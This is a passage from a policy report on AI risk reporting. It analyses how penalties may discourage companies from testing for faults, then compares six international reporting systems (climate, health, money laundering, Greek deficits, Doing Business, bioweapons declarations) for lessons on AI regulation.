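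### Do penalties teach firms not to look?

A company can't conceal a fault it hasn't found, so if the law punishes only companies that knew about a danger, the legally safest course may be not to look for one.

Suppose a test costs $1 million and has a 20% chance of revealing a fault that would cost $40 million to report and fix. A company that reports whatever it finds can expect to spend 1 + 0.2 × 40 = $9 million. If it skips the test, there is still a 20% chance that the fault exists, but only a 10% chance that an existing fault comes to light and costs the company $200 million. Its expected loss is 0.2 × 0.1 × 200 = $4 million, so the company saves $5 million by skipping the test. Raising the penalty for concealing a known fault would not change this.

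A penalty for skipping the test would give the company a reason to run it. The penalty would need to be only slightly above $5 million, because a regulator can immediately see that a required result is missing but may never discover that one was hidden. In this example, California's maximum penalty of $1 million would be too low, and the European maximum would be high enough. California also penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks, but that gives them a reason to promise fewer tests.

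Leniency could have the same effect. If prompt reporting cut the $40 million to less than $15 million, testing would be the cheaper choice. But a regulator can reduce only part of the cost, because no government can waive the loss from a delayed product.

Keeping confidential reporting separate from enforcement, as Wei and Heim suggest, would also make engineers more willing to look for near misses and describe them. But the two systems would need a firm rule about what information they may share. If the body that takes confidential reports could never pass anything on, a company might report a problem to it just to keep evidence from enforcers. The rule could protect the confidential report but let investigators obtain the same facts from logs and witnesses.

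Outside assessors also weaken the objection, because a company that lets them run their own searches no longer controls what they find. METR's task at OpenAI explicitly includes looking for failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. A legal duty to run listed tests can't do this, since legislators can list only the dangers they have already thought of. But an invited assessor can look only where the company has agreed, so the original problem returns unless the law also decides who gets access.

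## What happened to international reporting systems in other fields?

Most rules on AI risk reports are too new for anyone to know whether they make companies and governments more truthful, but other fields have collected reports from countries for decades. In The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the United Nations University notes that the World Health Organization (WHO), the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency all use national self-assessments. These cost the UN little, but their quality varies, and some may arrive late or incomplete. Fournier-Tombs expects the UN Panel on AI to begin with a global assessment and treats national reports as a possible later step. Governments that want national reports on AI can learn from six older systems.

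### Climate reports

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries report their greenhouse gas emissions and their progress towards climate targets that they set for themselves. Since 2024, rich and poor countries have followed the same rules. They fill in standard electronic tables, experts from other countries review each report, and governments then question one another about their progress. A developing country that lacks the capacity for certain requirements can simplify or skip them, but generally has to explain why and estimate when it will improve. The poorest countries and small island states can choose when to report.

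The first transparency reports under the Paris Agreement were due by 31 December 2024. Moosmann (2025), in *A First Look at Biennial Transparency Reports Under the Paris Agreement*, counted 86. Of the 120 countries that had to meet the deadline, 73 (61%) did. The other 13 reports came from countries that could choose when to report. Some reports were incomplete, and Uzbekistan's contained only an emissions inventory. Moosmann suggests that the countries that missed the deadline may have lacked resources, waited for official approval or struggled with the reporting software, which the UN climate secretariat kept changing until December 2024.

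Many countries reported late under the Paris Agreement. By July 2026, 105 of 119 countries (88%) had filed everything required of them, according to UNFCCC's *Report on the 17th meeting of the Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance* (2026). (The total fell by one after the United States left the agreement.) UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) reports that the committee opened 208 cases in 2025 over missing reports and climate targets. The committee calls itself non-punitive, so it sends letters and offers consultations. Some countries would probably have reported without a letter, and 12 had not answered any letters by July 2026.

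The common tables made a visible difference. UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025) covers the first 101 reports. Using their standard information on climate targets, the secretariat could assess the progress of 79 countries and found that 50 had begun to move towards their 2030 targets. There were no standard methods for reporting on loss and damage, the harm that climate change does despite efforts to adapt. The 61 countries that covered it wrote anything from one page or less to more than 20 pages, and the secretariat could not summarise their information in a standard way. The same governments wrote both parts in the same year, so the contrast is good evidence that a common format helps.

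But common tables cannot make different targets comparable. If a country emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and 80 million in 2005, a target of 60 million is a 40% cut from 1990 but a 25% cut from 2005. *Climate transparency's unmet promises* (Gupta, van Asselt and colleagues, 2025), an opinion article, argues that extra detail will not solve this problem until governments agree on basics such as a common base year. AI developers' thresholds for dangerous capabilities raise the same problem.

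The expert reviewers check only whether a report follows the rules. The system deliberately keeps them from judging whether a country's efforts are ambitious or fair. Some countries have set targets that depend on conditions such as foreign aid, and these countries decide for themselves whether the conditions have been met, according to UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026). The compliance committee can discuss "significant and persistent inconsistencies" in a report only if the country consents, and it has not yet settled what that phrase means. Judged by Bovens's definition of accountability, the system makes countries explain themselves and answer questions, but the forum has limited power to judge them and the consequences are slight.

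Even this limited review takes a lot of work. *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?*, a 2016 discussion paper, examined an older system that covered about 40 industrialised countries. It estimated that reviews took 4,000 working days a year, or about 100 days per country. Yet when countries revised their 2008 emissions figures in later reports, most changes were smaller than the uncertainty in the figures. The paper recommended a simpler and cheaper review. That seems reasonable, but the small changes could understate the reviews' value, because a country that expects reviewers may prepare its first figures more carefully.

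The new system covers almost five times as many countries. The COP 31 Presidency's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft decision from the November 2026 climate conference, counts 140 first reports and 112 expert reviews. The next reports are due on 31 December 2026, so about 28 countries may have to write a second report before anyone has reviewed their first. Reviewers are hard to find, and the UNFCCC's *BTR Review Newsletter* reports that a growing number of experts from developed countries have declined to take part for lack of funding or time.

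Reporting also burdens small governments. In UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026), many countries say they rely on foreign consultants and a few trained officials, whose knowledge is lost when they leave. Small island states complain that the software suits large emitters better. Of the 66 developing countries in the secretariat's synthesis, 47 used at least one of the permitted simplifications. Capacity can grow, but slowly. *National GHG inventory capacity in developing countries* (White, 2024) presents an assessment in which roughly half of 133 developing countries had improved their emissions inventories since 1997.

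It is much less clear that reporting has led countries to do more about climate change. Gupta and colleagues did not find that countries that report extensively tend to be more ambitious. Climate Strategies' *Transparency Adherence Indices* suggests that where good reporting and ambition do go together, the ambition may come first, because a government that is proud of its policies has more reason to describe them.

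AI regulators could easily copy climate reporting's fixed deadline, its public count of late reports and its rule that a country must explain what it leaves out. They should also finish the reporting software well before the deadline. The measurements are harder to copy. Countries can convert different greenhouse gases into equivalent tonnes of carbon dioxide, and outsiders can estimate much of a country's emissions from the fuel it burns. AI risk has no such common unit, and outsiders can't infer much about a model's capabilities from sales figures.

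### Health scores

The International Health Regulations require 196 countries to rate each year how well they can detect and control outbreaks. After the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016, WHO added the Joint External Evaluation, in which foreign experts and national officials assess the country together. *Evaluating implementation of International Health Regulations core capacities* (Razavi, Collins and colleagues, 2021) describes this evaluation as voluntary and intended to take place every four to five years. Because both assessments rate countries from level 1 to level 5 on matters such as laboratory testing and emergency planning, researchers can compare the scores to estimate how much countries overrate themselves.

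Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity*, compared countries' self-assessments with joint evaluations from the same year, matching questions that measured the same thing. They used 108 pairs of assessments from 93 countries between 2016 and 2023. On a 100-point scale, countries scored themselves an average of 13 points higher than they scored in the joint evaluations. This is about two-thirds of a level, since each level is worth 20 points. The gap was largest for countries in the middle of the scale.

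The gap also shrank, from 20 points in 2016–2017 to 8 in 2018–2020 and 6 in 2022–2023. In the latest period, 25 of the 28 matched questions showed no statistically significant difference. Countries may have become more honest because they expected outsiders to check. But WHO also rewrote both questionnaires so that their wording matched better, and different countries took part in each period. Only 22 evaluations date from the latest period, so some real differences may have been too small to detect. All the researchers work for WHO, which designed both assessments, although the scores are public.

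The gap between the two assessments was 23 points in South-East Asia and 8 in Europe. Part of this difference may be due to timing rather than more honest reporting by European governments. In South-East Asia, 70% of the evaluations took place in 2016–2017, when the worldwide average gap was largest, compared with 33% in Europe. However, the two assessments agreed less in Europe in the latest editions than before.

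Inflated self-scores overstate how well prepared countries are, but they can still put countries in roughly the right order. *An ecological study on the association between International Health Regulations (IHR) core* found correlations of 0.51 to 0.79 between the two assessments, where 1 would mean perfect agreement in ranking and spacing.

The COVID-19 pandemic then tested whether even the joint evaluations measured the right things. *Joint External Evaluation scores and communicable disease deaths* (Jain, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) studied 91 countries, adjusting for factors such as age, access to health care and governance. Each additional percentage point in a country's evaluation score was associated with about 3% fewer deaths from communicable diseases in 2019. But higher-scoring countries had recorded more COVID-19 deaths after three months, and there was no significant relationship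 after six or twelve. *Evaluation of joint external evaluation to COVID-19 and other infectious diseases mortality* reached a similar conclusion from 96 countries.

Jain and colleagues offer several explanations. The evaluation focused more on whether a country had laboratories and plans than on whether it could expand testing quickly or whether the plans were good. Political leaders also made many of the decisions that health agencies would make in a smaller outbreak.

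Countries also differed in how completely they recorded deaths. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) estimates that high-income countries recorded about 75% of their COVID-19 deaths by the end of 2021, and sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. At the same true death rate, the high-income countries would have reported more than eight times as many deaths per person. A country with more complete records could therefore look badly prepared to prevent deaths.

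Ledesma and colleagues mainly used the Global Health Security Index, a private index whose scores correlate closely with the joint evaluations (0.82, according to *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health*). After they corrected for missing deaths and age, a 10% higher score was associated with about 16% fewer deaths in the first 100 days. For the first 300 days, the estimate was 10% fewer deaths, but the margin of error reached zero. These results are a serious reason not to dismiss the scores, but they are not conclusive, because the corrected death figures come from a statistical model and one of the researchers works for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index.

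*Learning from COVID-19*, a review of earlier research, found that countries that scored themselves higher generally had fewer COVID-19 cases, but that some high-scoring countries had many deaths.

AI companies could copy this approach by scoring themselves every year and having outside assessors occasionally score them on the same questions. If a company rated its safeguards 4 out of 5 and outside assessors rated them 3, readers would know to discount its next self-rating. The questions would have to cover performance under pressure, because a company that has used its incident plan well against one misbehaving agent may still be unable to stop hundreds at once.

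### Money laundering

Health evaluators cannot punish a country that scores poorly. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, has more influence because banks take its verdicts into account. It sets 40 standards for preventing money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons programmes. The FATF and nine regional bodies together cover more than 200 countries and territories.

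Officials from other countries evaluate each FATF member. They study its laws, visit for about two weeks and write a report that the members debate and adopt. Since 2013 they have given separate grades for whether the country has the right laws and whether these work in practice. A country with poor results usually has a year to improve. If it does not, the FATF may put it on the "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. The "black list" is for the most serious cases, currently North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

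Neither the standards nor the grey list legally requires banks to stop doing business with a country, but many become more cautious. The political scientist Julia Morse found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that listing made countries adopt more of the laws the FATF recommends. Morse attributes this largely to pressure from international banks.

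Estimates of the economic damage vary. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) studied 89 developing and emerging economies and estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of national income. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) used records of bank transfers and found that grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017) found no reliable effect of blacklisting on cross-border bank flows. The effect of a list is hard to isolate because a country with weak financial controls may lose investors for other reasons at the same time. The research suggests that listing often does economic harm, but the 7.6% estimate is too uncertain to use as a forecast.

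Changing a law is easier than changing what banks and courts do. The FATF reported in 2022 that 76% of countries had satisfactorily implemented its standards, up from 36% in 2012, but that many were still not using their new laws effectively. There is no reliable measure of how much money criminals launder, so nobody can tell whether these efforts have reduced it.

The lists can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Banks may close the accounts of charities or stop handling money that migrants send home, because checking each customer costs more than the business is worth. Listing decisions are also political. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not list the country, although Ukraine repeatedly asked it to. In 2024 the FATF changed its criteria to put fewer of the poorest countries under review for listing.

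An AI regulator without the power to fine companies could look to other businesses to put pressure on developers, as the FATF relies on banks. Insurers might charge more to cover products from developers with poor evaluations, and hospitals might refuse to buy them. This would work only if buyers trusted the evaluators and could switch to another supplier. The evaluations would also need to grade results separately from policies, as the FATF's do. Otherwise developers might write excellent safety policies and change little else.

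### Greek deficits

EU countries report their deficits to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, twice a year. They use common accounting rules and tables, because under EU law deficits should not exceed 3% of gross domestic product. Greece's figures were still badly wrong. In 2004 it revised its deficit for 1999, the year used to judge whether it could join the euro, from 1.8% to 3.4%. The European Commission then asked for stronger powers to check national accounts, but member governments gave it less than it wanted.

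In October 2009 a new Greek government raised its estimate of that year's deficit from 3.7% to 12.5% of GDP. The final figure, produced under the next head of statistics, Andreas Georgiou, and published by Eurostat in November 2010, was 15.4%. By then lenders had lost confidence in Greece, and it had needed an international rescue. Misreporting hid the debt problem while there was still time to deal with it more gradually, although it did not create the debt.

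Outsiders might have found warning signs in the data. In many large collections of financial figures, the share of numbers that begin with the digit d is close to

log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Benford's law predicts that in many large datasets about 30% of the figures will start with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. People who invent numbers tend to spread the first digits more evenly. *Fact and Fiction in EU-Governmental Economic Data* (Rauch, Göttsche and colleagues, 2011) found that Greece's figures departed further from this pattern than those of any other euro country. The paper came out after the scandal over Greece's figures. Because an unusual pattern can have innocent causes, the test is better for choosing whom to audit than for proving fraud. It would not work on most AI test scores, which range only from 0 to 100%, but it might help auditors check a developer's large tables of usage figures.

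EU governments gave Eurostat stronger powers in July 2010. If Eurostat suspects a serious problem, its staff can visit a country and inspect the accounts of ministries, regions, local authorities and social security funds. A 2011 law added fines of up to 0.2% of GDP for countries that misrepresent deficit or debt figures, deliberately or through serious negligence. Under this law, the EU fined Spain €18.9 million in 2015 over hidden health spending in Valencia, and Austria €26.8 million in 2018 over the accounts of Salzburg.

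Since November 2010 Eurostat has accepted Greece's deficit figures without formal reservations. The new powers probably helped, but Greece also reformed its statistical office and had international lenders examining its budget, so the effect of each is impossible to measure separately.

After Georgiou corrected the figures, Greek prosecutors accused him of inflating the deficit and so harming the state, a charge that carried a possible life sentence. Courts eventually cleared him of it. But in 2017 an appeal court gave him a suspended two-year sentence because he had not put the figures to a vote of his office's board before sending them to Eurostat. European rules made him responsible for the statistics, and a vote would probably not have made them more accurate. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Greece had violated his right to a fair trial.

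An AI institute could face a similar conflict if its director published a finding that ended a large investment or forced a popular product off the market. Eurostat endorsed Georgiou's figures but could not stop a national prosecution, so officials who follow professional standards also need protection under national law. Governments also refused to give Eurostat adequate powers when the first false figures came to light, and granted them only after a much larger crisis.

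### The Doing Business ranking

Greek officials reported on their own government, but the World Bank's Doing Business reports, which began in 2003, relied on local lawyers, accountants and other experts. These experts described how regulations applied to a standard imaginary company, estimating, for example, how many days it would take to register the company or get permission to build a warehouse. The Bank turned their answers into scores, and later into a single ranking that covered 190 economies.

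The ranking was very influential even though it had no legal force. In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) combined data on reforms, experiments with investors and a study of India, and concluded that the ranking had changed business regulation around the world. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, set a goal of reaching the top 50. The country rose from 142nd in the 2015 edition to 63rd in the 2020 edition, although part of the rise came from changes in the Bank's method.

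A better rank in the World Bank's Doing Business report did not necessarily mean that business had become easier. *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) compared the report's legal waiting times for an imaginary company with the times that managers of real companies reported, and found that they matched poorly. Some firms got permits much faster than the law suggested, perhaps because they had connections. Using an imaginary company made legal rules comparable across countries, but the results were a poor guide to what most companies experienced.

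In 2013 an independent panel had already advised the Bank to keep the data and drop the overall ranking, but the Bank kept both. In 2020 the Bank suspended publication after staff internally reported irregularities in the data. Its review found that China should have ranked 85th in the 2018 edition instead of 78th. In the 2020 edition, Saudi Arabia should have ranked 63rd instead of 62nd, and Azerbaijan 28th instead of 34th.

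The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the Bank and concluded in September 2021 that staff had altered China's data under pressure from senior managers, at a time when the Bank wanted China's support for a capital increase. It found that staff had also altered Saudi Arabia's data, which moved the country ahead of Jordan on the list of most improved economies, and that some staff had not objected because they feared retaliation. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive in 2017 and later head of the IMF, denied applying improper pressure, and the IMF's board kept her in office. The Bank ended Doing Business on the day it published the findings.

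These few errors removed the main reason to trust the rest of the data, which was that the Bank had no stake in any country's position, though they do not show that most of the data were false. The Bank also sold advice to some of the governments it ranked. Business Ready, which replaced Doing Business, adds surveys of real companies, publishes materials that let outsiders reproduce the scores, and has no single overall ranking.

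Public rankings of AI developers carry similar dangers. A one-place change can make headlines even when the scores barely differ, so companies have a reason to pressure the people who calculate the rankings. An institute that tests models with a developer's permission is also in an awkward position, much as the Bank was with a large shareholder. Publishing the data and every later correction would make tampering easier to detect. Staff would also need a way to report it outside their own management.

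### Biological weapons declarations

In 1986, members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to exchange yearly declarations on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. They use common forms, but members face no penalty for failing to submit one, and no international inspectorate checks the contents. Fewer than half of the members took part each year until the early 2020s, when participation rose to just over half. Some governments share their declarations only with other members. The Soviet Union took part in the late 1980s while running a huge secret biological weapons programme. Other governments learned much about the programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. Voluntary declarations can still help honest governments reassure one another, but a government can leave out what it wants to hide or submit nothing.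 A voluntary form for AI developers would have the same weakness unless someone could check the answers.

### Comparing the six systems

"Protection of the reporter" can mean protecting a state from unfair treatment or protecting the people who produce its figures. The table includes both.

| System | Common format | Outside check | Consequence | Protection of the reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
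| Climate reports | Common tables for emissions, targets and support | Expert review, without judging ambition | Letters and consultations | Poorer countries can simplify some parts |
| Health scores | Questions with five levels | Voluntary joint evaluation | Publicity | No penalty for a low score |
| Money-laundering evaluations | 40 standards, and separate grades for results | Evaluation by other members | Listing, which can drive away banks and investors | Usually a year to improve before listing |
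| EU deficit figures | Common accounting rules and tables | Limited before 2010; inspection of accounts since then | Fines since 2011 | Rules on independence, which did not prevent Georgiou's prosecution |
| Doing Business | A standard imaginary company | Mostly the Bank's own staff, with occasional outside reviews | A public rank that could affect reforms and investment | Weak: some staff feared retaliation |
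| Biological weapons declarations | Common forms | None | None | Governments can restrict who reads them |

Six cases are too few to show which of the four features matters most. Even if each feature is treated as either present or absent, there are 16 possible combinations, and six systems can cover at most six of them. The systems also differ in their subjects, their ages and the wealth of the countries involved. Greece and Doing Business are included because their failures became famous, so they are not evidence of how often such failures occur. The six cases also leave out systems that worked without attracting attention and systems that governments abandoned before anyone studied them.

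These cases are mainly useful as counterexamples to simple claims. Greece and the Soviet Union both gave dishonest answers on common forms, so a common format does not guarantee honesty. Doing Business had great influence on governments without any power to punish them, so a reporting system can have consequences without legal penalties. But that influence also gave governments a reason to want a better rank, which suggests that a system needs stronger checks as more depends on its results.

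Comparisons within a single system are stronger evidence than comparisons between systems, because more circumstances stay the same. The best examples are the two parts of the climate reports, one with standard tables and one without, and the paired health scores. They support the modest conclusions that common definitions make reports easier to combine and that self-assessments tend to be more favourable than assessments that involve outsiders.

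All six systems assess countries, so these conclusions don't automatically apply to AI companies. A company may be easier to hold to account than a state, because it can lose its customers or go bankrupt, and one government can order it to hand over records. But it can also move its staff and computers abroad. Aviation's incident reports are a closer match, since many of them come from companies.
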